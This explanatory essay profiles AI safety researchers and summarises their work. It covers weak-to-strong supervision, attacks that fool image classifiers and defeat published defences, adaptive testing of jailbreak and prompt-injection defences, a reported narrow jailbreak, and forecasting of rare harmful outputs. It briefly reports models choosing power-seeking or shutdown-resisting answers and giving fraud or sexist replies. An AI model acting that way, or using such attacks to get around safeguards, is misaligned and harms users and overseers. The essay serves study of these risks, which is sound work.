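Companies align chatbots largely by having people rate their replies and training the models to produce more of what the raters liked. This works only if the raters can tell a good reply from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted.

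OpenAI had no superhuman model on which to test a solution, so the team used an analogy in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large model stood in for the superhuman system. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. They also trained the large model separately on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this score the ceiling.

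They measured success by the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closed:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 90%. If the strong model gets 81% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. If it only copied the weak model, it would score 60% and recover nothing. The measure does not show how large the gap was. If the weak model scored 88% and the ceiling was 90%, a strong model that scored 89.4% would also have recovered 70% of the gap, but would have improved on the weak model by only 1.4 points.

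The large model could do better than the weak labels it was trained on because it had already learned a great deal from text. If that included how to judge, say, whether a review was favourable, the labels only had to indicate that this was the task. The danger was that the model would instead learn to predict its weak supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest, a range that a university group could not have produced itself. In nearly every combination, the student model outperformed its supervisor, but the margin varied widely.

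| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, each with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the two models were closer in size | Training a series of intermediate models |
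| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on text without labels |

The language results were the most encouraging, partly because larger students recovered more of the gap. To improve them, the researchers also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained by a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, could perform nearly as well as GPT-3.5. The change made smaller students slightly worse, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse.

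In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor. This is a bad sign for the real problem, which is supervising models that are far ahead of people. The team did better when the weak model taught a slightly stronger one, which then taught a stronger one, and so on up to the largest. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

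The ChatGPT task is the closest of the three to how companies align their products. Companies train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with that model. Weak supervision worked worst on this task, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training from human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research. That seems fair, so the headline figure of nearly 80% should not be taken as a forecast for chatbots.

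They also found that the students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because the students agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the models was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing its first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its best point would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

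Surprisingly, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This gives some hope that very capable models would not simply absorb human errors.

The hope depends on how good the analogy is, and Burns and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in it. First, a large model has no particular familiarity with a small model's mistakes, but a superhuman model will have read so much human writing that it will probably find it easy to predict what a person would say. It may therefore copy its human supervisors much more readily. Second, the large models in the experiment had already read text by people who were good at the tasks. If a future model worked out something that no human had ever written down, a weak supervisor might find it harder to draw out.

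The researchers also compared their results with the correct answers many times while developing the methods, which could have led them to choose methods that happened to suit those tests. To guard against this, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until later. They still called the methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

Later theoretical work supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper bounds on the strong model's errors and traced the main limitations to the weak model and the training objective. It concluded that the weak model needs to perform well on new data, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and that too much training on its labels does harm, which fits the copying that Burns and colleagues observed. The results also suggest that the method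 can achieve much only when the supervision is already good.

The OpenAI paper continued the work Burns had begun at Berkeley. He was the first of its ten primary authors, and it was accepted for a talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Both papers assume that a model already has knowledge beyond what its supervisors can teach it, and try to draw it out. The OpenAI paper also cites the Berkeley probe and presents its experiments as a general way to study the same kind of problem. These links are reasonable evidence that his doctoral research shaped what he did next, even if he never completed the degree.

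### The end of the superalignment team

Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and the company disbanded the team that year, before its four years were up. In a public post quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time.

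Part of the dispute was about computing power. According to TIME's 2024 profile of Leike, he wrote that his team had struggled to get what it needed, despite the promised 20%. Altman thanked him and said OpenAI was committed to doing more. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the team received, but a shortage would be serious for this kind of research, because the weak-to-strong experiments involved training many pairs of models, and the most informative of them used the company's largest.

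Burns's page gives no date or reason for his departure from OpenAI. By December 2024 he was at Anthropic, according to his LinkedIn profile as reported by Weslan Hansen of MeriTalk, a government technology news site. His title there was member of technical staff, which AI companies give to many kinds of researchers and engineers, so little about his work can be inferred from it. The four papers on his page are a selection, and none dates from his time at Anthropic.

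### The CAISI appointment

CAISI, which dates from November 2023, tests models for dangers such as cybersecurity weaknesses, often before their release. Burns was a natural candidate to run it because he had spent years studying how to judge a model's answers and had worked at two of the leading developers.

Burns was a difficult choice for the US evaluation agency because his last employer, Anthropic, was in a legal dispute with the Trump administration. The dispute came after Anthropic told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

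News organisations disagree about what happened next. The Washington Post's Ian Duncan cited sources who said the White House had pushed Burns out after four days as head of CAISI, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. According to Hansen, the Post also reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a story for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, gave a milder version. Her sources said that the department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to a note on the story, an earlier version had reported that Burns would leave CAISI,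 so the site changed its account of the disputed point. It kept to the new version in its July story, *SCOOP* (2026).

The two accounts may be compatible, since new employees often spend their first days on onboarding and Burns could have worked for four days without fully taking over. The official's thanks for his "willingness" to serve fit the account in which he never really started, but they are also a tactful way to describe a very short stay. Other outlets have mostly followed the Post. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* describes Burns as Fall's predecessor and repeats the four-day figure, and MeriTalk counts him as a director who resigned.

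The reason is less certain than the sequence of events. The department did not publicly blame Anthropic, and the Post relied on unnamed sources. Their explanation is plausible given the dispute with the Pentagon, though Burns's employer was publicly known. If the sources are right, the people who objected to him were probably not the people who had picked him.

A government could also have hesitated for an ordinary reason. CAISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a director who had just left one of them would have to persuade the others that he would treat them fairly. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so if the agency avoids anyone with such ties, it will have trouble finding a director who knows the models as well as Burns did.

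Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. The Commerce Department praised his scientific leadership when it announced his appointment in April. He resigned in July.

A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In its April statement, the department had simply called Fall the next director. Arvind Raman took over as acting director. He had become head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, on 30 June. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

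This turnover matters more at CAISI than at an agency with legal powers. The Next Web notes that developers take part in its testing voluntarily, and that submitting new models 30 days before release is also voluntary under a June executive order. Companies have to trust CAISI with unreleased products, and that trust is harder to build when the person in charge keeps changing.

As of late July 2026, Burns had not said on his own page where he went next. The page listed his four papers and his speedcubing records, but no current job.

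## Nicholas Carlini, from breaking image classifiers to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini came to AI safety through computer security. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018 under David Wagner. He then worked at Google for seven years before moving to Anthropic in 2025. An undated version of his home page lists both degrees but still gives Google DeepMind as his employer.

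Carlini was interested in codes before neural networks. He grew up programming in Silicon Valley and wrote a high-school paper on breaking simple ciphers, according to a June 2026 Wall Street Journal profile republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. Wagner had also worked on ciphers, which made him a natural adviser for Carlini.

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. A cipher that depends on a secret design fails when the design leaks. Carlini and Wagner applied the same rule to machine learning. They considered a defence effective only if it survived an attacker who knew how it worked and had built an attack specifically for it.

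### The smallest change that fools a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. By 2016 researchers knew how to make them for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. They chose a wrong label for a picture and looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier give that label.

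A computer can't easily search for this directly. The label flips suddenly from one answer to another, so most small changes have no visible effect and give no hint of whether they are helping. Carlini and Wagner therefore worked with the scores that the network computes for every possible label just before it answers. Their program looks for the change δ to a picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

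size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is how far the label the attacker wants trails the highest-scoring other label, or zero once the wanted label is ahead. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 7 to be labeled a 1, and the network scores the 7 at 12 and the 1 at 4. Then f is 8. The program computes the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would reduce the sum. It adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats the process thousands of times. Once the 1 has caught up, f is zero and the program only has to reduce the size of the change.

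The number c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the program doesn't change the picture, and if it is too large, the program makes bigger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that still produced the wrong label. They also tried seven versions of f and found that the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst did, which was the version earlier researchers had suggested most often.

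They measured the size of a change in three ways: the number of pixels altered, the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, and the largest change to any one pixel. The attacks succeeded on every picture they tried, from handwritten digits to photographs. On one widely used photograph classifier, they could get any label they wanted by changing each pixel by the smallest step an image file can record, a change nobody could see.

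This kind of search can miss the smallest change, so it sets only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness. A better attack might show that the classifier is less robust.

The main target was defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It involves training one network, then training a second of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled the defended networks every time. The changes to the images had to be larger than for undefended networks, by about a quarter for digits and 80% for small photographs, measured by overall distance. Carlini and Wagner called the defence's benefit marginal, which seems fair given how small the changes had been to begin with.

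They also worked out why the earlier tests had gone wrong. Distillation made the network's internal scores roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed its output probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient down to zero. Without a gradient to follow, the older attack programs stopped. The adversarial examples still existed, and dividing the scores by a hundred was enough to get one of the old attacks working again. Another still failed after the same fix, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

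### Why seven conference defences had looked safe

Later defences had to face stronger attacks, and several appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out two with mathematical proofs and one that was claimed only to stop attackers without such access.

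Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling the gradient, much as distillation had. Six of these failed completely, with accuracy falling to 9% or less when the researchers attacked the defence on its own. The seventh, Defense-GAN, failed partly, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

| Defence | Why it had looked safe | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel as a string of ones and zeros | An attack that its inventors designed for it left accuracy at 50% | 0% |
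| Compressing the picture or rebuilding it from patches | Its inventors could not break it and thought the hidden random choices protected it | 0% |
| Switching off parts of the network at random | They had tried only a single-step attack, using one random draw | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | They thought an attack covering many random choices was computationally impossible | 0% |
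| Cleaning the picture with a second network (PixelDefend) | They thought an attack through both networks was too difficult and costly | 9% |
| Spotting altered pictures by their distance from similar ones | They had tried to evade the detector and failed | 5% |
| Rebuilding the picture with an image generator (Defense-GAN) | The rebuilding takes many steps, which makes the gradient unusable | 55% |

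The new attacks got past each of these obstacles. When a defence cleaned the picture first, the researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if that step did nothing. The result is roughly right because a good cleaning step returns nearly the same picture. When a defence made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them.

The inventors of these defences had all tested them, some with attacks designed for the purpose. But an attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and they had too readily assumed that their defences were strong, which is an easy mistake for people who hope their work has succeeded.

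Some of the evidence against the defences was already in the papers that proposed them. The first defence in the table had a stronger version, which scored 80% against an attack with full access to the model. Adversarial examples made on a different model, without that access, lowered its score to 67%. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the full-access attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of a faulty attack. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always be able to fool the classifier, so an attack that doesn't reach 100% success under those conditions isn't working properly.

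The two defences that survived both relied on adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its full range. The other kept only about 15%, even though the attacker was limited to smaller changes. Neither was reliable enough for a self-driving car, but both performed about as well as their inventors had claimed, unlike the other seven.

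Athalye and colleagues used these cases to define an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, uses everything known about the defence, and respects only the limits in the threat model. If the defenders then change the defence, they must test it against a new attack designed for the new version. Slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

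### Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026

Research on language models did not keep up this standard. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, and others prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads.

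Many of the original teams had checked their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, which shows only that those attacks no longer work. Nasr and colleagues judged this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

AI companies have since become more careful in their claims. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that British government testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock all of the model's restricted abilities. The company also conceded that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

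This is better evidence than a fixed list, because the testers could change their approach as they went. But the number of hours shows only how hard people looked. Athalye and colleagues had asked for claims that others could check, such as a stated accuracy against a stated kind of attacker.

Within days of the release, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws that it should not have revealed. Anthropic classed this as a possible narrow jailbreak, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog, so its claim about universal jailbreaks still stood. The distinction is real, but it did little to reassure the US government, which responded by banning foreign use of the model.

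An official who wants a model that nobody can jailbreak is asking for something no company knows how to build. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* points out that language model security has no complete fix, and that OpenAI has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Adaptive testing is useful mainly for finding out how much a safeguard can be trusted and what else is needed in case it fails.

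### Choosing between a company, a nonprofit and a university

After finishing his doctorate, Carlini joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He called it a dream job and the best place to do open research on the problems he thought most important. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, and he became unhappy with how the combined organisation handled publication. In *Career Update*, a statement dated 5 March, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving and what else he had considered.

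Carlini thinks research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field has much to learn and little time. He also thinks scientific papers should say what is true, without promotional language or lawyerly hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Outsiders might not have noticed, since he was still publishing, but he said he had managed this only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules.

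This is Carlini's side of a dispute, and he chose not to make the details public. He praised his colleagues and direct managers and blamed only the leadership. The 2025 paper on language-model defences, which came out seven months later, has six authors from Google DeepMind, so the company did not block all work of this kind, though we can't tell from this how difficult the approval process was.

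Carlini spent several months deciding whether to join Anthropic or start a security nonprofit. Several funders were interested in the nonprofit, and he had worked out many of the practical details. He also briefly considered applying for a university post.

Carlini studies the security of large models, and he chose Anthropic mainly because working at a company that trains them would let him influence their design before release. Outside researchers usually can't study a model until it is public. But early access would help only if the people who decide on releases listened to him, and he had just left a company whose leaders, by his account, had made his work harder.

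The second reason was that he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others on theirs. He believed that many of his papers were convincing because he was good at building things himself. Professors and heads of nonprofits both spend much of their time advising, so this counted against both alternatives. MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, does list him among its Anthropic mentors, but that is a much smaller commitment than supervising a doctoral student for five years.

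He also wanted a decision he could reverse. If Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months and harm nobody but himself. He would have felt obliged to give a nonprofit or a university two or three years, to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. Wanting a reversible choice makes sense for someone who expects AI to change quickly, but it also favours an existing employer over almost anything new. If every able researcher reasoned this way, the field would have very few new organisations.

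Carlini anticipated the objection that he was leaving one large company for another. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to its junior researchers, and they seemed to share his views on publishing safety research. He still did not trust Anthropic completely, and he advised readers never to trust any company completely. He committed to one year, after which he would reconsider.

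He also acknowledged that his choice might not suit other people. Anthropic had given him assurances about his work that it might not give someone else, and he recognised that few people can set the terms of their own employment. A new graduate with the same three options would have to weigh the first reason differently, since a junior employee has less chance of changing how a company designs its models.

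### After the first year

Carlini stayed at Anthropic beyond the year. The podcast hosts Wilson and Gray (2026) introduced him as an Anthropic researcher in *Feature Interview* on 24 April 2026, and the company sent him to Washington in June. His statement doesn't give his start date, but the year was almost certainly over by June.

Anthropic pays Carlini to test whether hackers could use its models for spying, theft or sabotage, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. This is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. In his Berkeley papers, he studied attackers who fool a model rather than attackers who use one as a tool.

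Carlini has also worked on projects outside security at Anthropic. In February 2026 he published one in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, worked together to build a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team but thought it was still far from ready for real use.

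In early March Carlini told a conference of security researchers in San Francisco that current models were "better vulnerability researchers than I am". He had used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs billions of devices, and in the web-publishing program Ghost. He had never found a flaw in either before. With Mythos, which Anthropic had not yet announced, he found more flaws in a couple of weeks than in all his earlier work, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). By June, Hindustan Times reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws.

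There are reasons to be cautious about these claims. Carlini works for the company that sells the models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of a history of scare tactics. Dan Guido, who called Carlini the field's "professional skeptic", runs a firm that helped Anthropic process the flaws. But a program's maintainers can check and repair a software flaw themselves, so this claim is much easier to test than most claims about what an AI model can do. Carlini also has a record of doubting such warnings. In 2019 he thought OpenAI was unreasonable to suggest that its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release.

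Two days after the talk, he wrote a memo to his colleagues saying that Anthropic should not release Mythos yet. When the company announced the model that spring, it gave access only to a small group of partners, to look for weaknesses in important software. He had taken the job hoping for this sort of influence before a release, but the memo alone doesn't show that he changed the decision, since others at Anthropic may well have reached the same view.

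By June he was on the other side of a similar argument. After the government banned foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone and sent Carlini and other specialists to explain the safeguards to officials. The team argued that the world would be better off with Fable 5 released. This is consistent with his memo, because Fable 5 had safeguards that the earlier Mythos did not. But he was now defending his employer's safeguards after spending most of his career breaking other people's. If he had started the nonprofit, officials could have asked him to judge the dispute from outside.

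### Security before AI risk

Hendrycks had decided to work on AI safety before he reached Berkeley, and he chose his research accordingly. Carlini seems to have come to the subject through his research on how to break systems, because AI models turned out to be the systems that most needed breaking. In 2021 he co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Hendrycks, as the specialist in attacks.

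In 2024 Carlini told a group of alignment researchers that his own field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years on one small problem, classifying images correctly under attack, and had made very little progress. He thought the alignment researchers' problem was serious, but he spoke of it as theirs. Willison recorded him telling them, "You all have a harder problem and maybe less time."

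In his statement on joining Anthropic, Carlini said he did not expect full artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, within two or three years. He said he was very uncertain about this and would reconsider his plans if it began to look possible. In an essay later that month, he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most such work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways.

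Carlini's view of the danger changed most in 2026, because of what he found when he tested the models himself. His warning carries more weight because he had not expected AI to be dangerous all along, and someone who had might have read the same results as confirmation. At Berkeley he had learned to distrust a claim until he had tried to break it, and the claim that AI is dangerous held up when he attacked it. That training led him into safety work without Wagner having to persuade him to worry about AI.

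## Erik Jones, from auditing models to forecasting rare failures at Anthropic

At Berkeley, Erik Jones studied how to find a language model's failures before its users do, and he later did similar work at Anthropic. Of the four former students, he changed subject the least when he took a job.

Jones took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then became Steinhardt's doctoral student, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave him a fellowship in its class of 2022 to research the robustness of future machine-learning systems. Like Hendrycks, he had partly chosen his subject before he reached Berkeley. He began working on robustness at Stanford, and in 2020 he and Percy Liang, Steinhardt's own former adviser, published work on defending language software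 against deliberate typing errors. The work is listed under *Erik Jones* in dblp, a database of computer-science papers.

His first paper with Steinhardt dates from February 2022. They wrote six together, two of them with Anca Dragan. He had joined Anthropic by February 2025, when he put an Anthropic address on a paper, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025) lists him as a researcher there on 26 April 2025. It is unclear whether or when he finished his doctorate. Berkeley's 2026 list of theses does not include one by him.

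### Auditing as a search

Testers often look for a model's failures by writing prompts themselves or filling in templates. This finds the failures they can imagine, but a model may also go wrong on a phrase that nobody would think to try. Testers also have to start again for each new kind of failure.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) turns auditing into a search. The tester defines a scoring rule that gives high scores to a particular kind of failure, for example when a harmless prompt begins with a celebrity's name and the model continues it with abuse. A program then searches for high-scoring pairs of prompts and continuations in which the model would produce the continuation when given the prompt. To look for a different failure, the tester only has to change the scoring rule.

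The program found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make abusive statements about celebrities. It also found French prompts that the model continued in English, and prompts that led it to name the wrong person as the holder of a public office. Many of the prompts caused similar failures in GPT-3, despite its larger size and new training data.

However, many of these prompts were garbled strings of words that no user would type. A search like this can prove that a failure exists, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will happen, which Jones worked on next.

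### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in 100,000. The chance of at least one such answer in n queries is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is about 1% in a test of 1,000 queries, so the developer will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The chance rises to about 63% for 100,000 queries and over 99.99% for a million. Companies' models answer billions of queries a day, and tens of thousands of those answers would be dangerous.

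This calculation treats every query as equally risky, but queries differ greatly in risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses ten times might still get a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. They estimated this chance for each query, either by asking it many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. These estimates can show how close each query came to producing a dangerous answer, even in a test where none did.

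### Extending the line

The forecast depends on how the risk of the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the single riskiest has a 1-in-1,000 (10⁻³) chance. Going from the riskiest query in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 then reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3.

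The method assumes that the exponent will keep shrinking by a quarter with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an exponent of 2.25, which is a chance of about 0.6%. The riskiest of 100,000 would have a chance of about 2%. If pₙ is the chance for the riskiest query in n, the general rule is

−log(−log pₙ) = a · log n + b.

This is a straight line when plotted against log n. Jones and his co-authors fitted a and b to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended the line.

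Extreme-value statistics gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many measurements tends to follow one of three curves, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. One of these curves, the Gumbel distribution, produces the line above. The theory does not show that it is the right curve for language models. The argument for using it was partly an analogy with how regularly models improve as companies train them for longer.

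The forecast also requires the later queries to be of the same kind as the test queries, and the test has to be large enough for its ten riskiest queries to show the pattern. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is at the bottom from readings near the surface. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken only above it would lead to a bad forecast. The method could fail in the same way if some rare type of query, unlike any in the test, were much riskier.

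### How good the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and up to 90,000 others as the deployment, then compared the forecast with the results on the deployment queries. To check forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer, they reused queries to simulate deployments of up to 500,000. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of focusing on the riskiest ones.

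The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low, converted from the average errors in the paper.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a bad answer to the single riskiest query | About 50 | About 230 |
| The share of queries that get a bad answer more often than a set limit | About 6 | About 4,500 |
| The chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment | About 20 | About 330 |

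The new method is clearly better than the simpler one, but being wrong by a factor of 50 is not obviously good. Many of the chances were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference, and the average error for the riskiest query was less than two percentage points. Forecasts for that query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been much further off. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

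Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many different words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They put each of 10,000 queries to the model at least 100 times and checked whether its answers contained a key piece of information. Forecasts of the highest risk were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual value. In some cases, no test query got the information more than half the time, but a later one did. The method predicted 75% of these cases, which makes it useful as a warning, but a company that treated a low forecast as clearance would have missed the rest.

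Jones and colleagues also studied actions that a developer would not want, such as a model seeking power or resisting a shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it questions with two possible answers. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But in cases where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. A model's choice between two written answers may also be weak evidence of what it would do on a real task.

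Anthropic's summary gives the more flattering figure in each case. It includes the 5-point error but not the 14-point one. For misuse, Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is the result for one setting, 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000. It also reports that the forecasts were right about which of two models was better for automated red teaming 79% of the time when the choice was important. Across all the settings they were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Anthropic does acknowledge in the summary that the method isn't perfect, and the paper includes all these figures.

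The largest gap between test and deployment was about a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. Jones and his co-authors expected the line to continue that far, but checking it would have cost too much. They also left out attackers who adapt to the model, as Carlini's did. The method is therefore more convincing for ordinary users, whose past queries are a reasonable guide to their future ones.

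Another problem is that measuring a small chance takes many attempts. Jones and colleagues suggested using what is known about harmful answers to sample them more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then corrected for how much more likely it was to give harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate chances of around one in 10,000. This method reduces the number of samples needed for each measurement, but a developer would still have to extrapolate to queries that nobody has tried.

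### Ordinary questions that go wrong

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for categories of ordinary questions that often lead to bad answers. These categories are more specific than a forecast, which estimates how much trouble a developer should expect but not which users will run into it. They are also broader than the prompts from the 2023 search, few of which a real person would write. Jones was the last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Rahn and Qi did the work in an Anthropic fellows programme, so by then Jones seems to have been supervising the kind of research he had done as a student.

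They began with 1.4 million queries from public collections and had a language model describe each one in short statements, such as "The query asks about dogs." They used this data to train one model to propose categories and another to write realistic queries within a category. The model under test answered the queries, and a scoring model rated how badly each answer broke a given rule. The 12 rules, which included not being sexist and not encouraging crime, came from the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

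They searched in two ways. In the first, they trained the category-proposing model to favour categories that score badly. In the second, they kept the five worst queries found so far, asked a language model what those queries had in common, and tried new queries with some of those features. In every comparison, both methods found categories that scored worse than those found by random sampling, with about 100,000 queries to the tested model each time. The second method needed fewer queries, but the first usually found categories that scored slightly worse in the end.

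Some of the responses are hard to defend. When a user asked for ten short ideas for a "grey market" (unofficial but legal) car business, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud and putting the identities of legal cars on stolen ones. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a request for funny names for women's courses with a list of sexist stereotypes. Other examples are weaker evidence of a failure. Meta's Llama 3.1 was counted as breaking the rule against advocating AI supremacy because it predicted that AI would rule humanity in the 24th century, but the user had asked for a timeline of the distant future, and the model was predicting AI rule rather than advocating it.

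Rahn and colleagues report that questions about future technology were much more likely to get such answers when they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A tester writing prompts by hand would be unlikely to try that combination.

The most surprising examples came from searches that filtered out overly explicit requests for bad behaviour. The comparison with random sampling did not use this filter, so it shows that the searches find bad categories quickly, but not how common the surprising examples are. The scoring model is another weak point, since an extensive enough search will also find answers that it scores incorrectly.

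### What Anthropic added

At Berkeley, Jones's search needed access to a model's internal calculations, so he audited GPT-2 and GPT-J, which anyone could download. For the forecasting paper, he could use unreleased versions of Claude, including some not yet trained as assistants and one trained to help with any request. The 2026 paper depended less on such access. Outsiders could use all seven of its models, and its queries were public, so a university group with enough money could have done much of the work.

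His colleagues may have mattered more. The forecasting paper had ten authors, including Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder whose earlier work on how models improve with scale inspired the argument for the Gumbel curve. Ethan Perez, whose automated red teaming was the closest earlier work to Jones's 2023 search, was also an author. So was William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, which meant Jones kept a connection to the university after the move.
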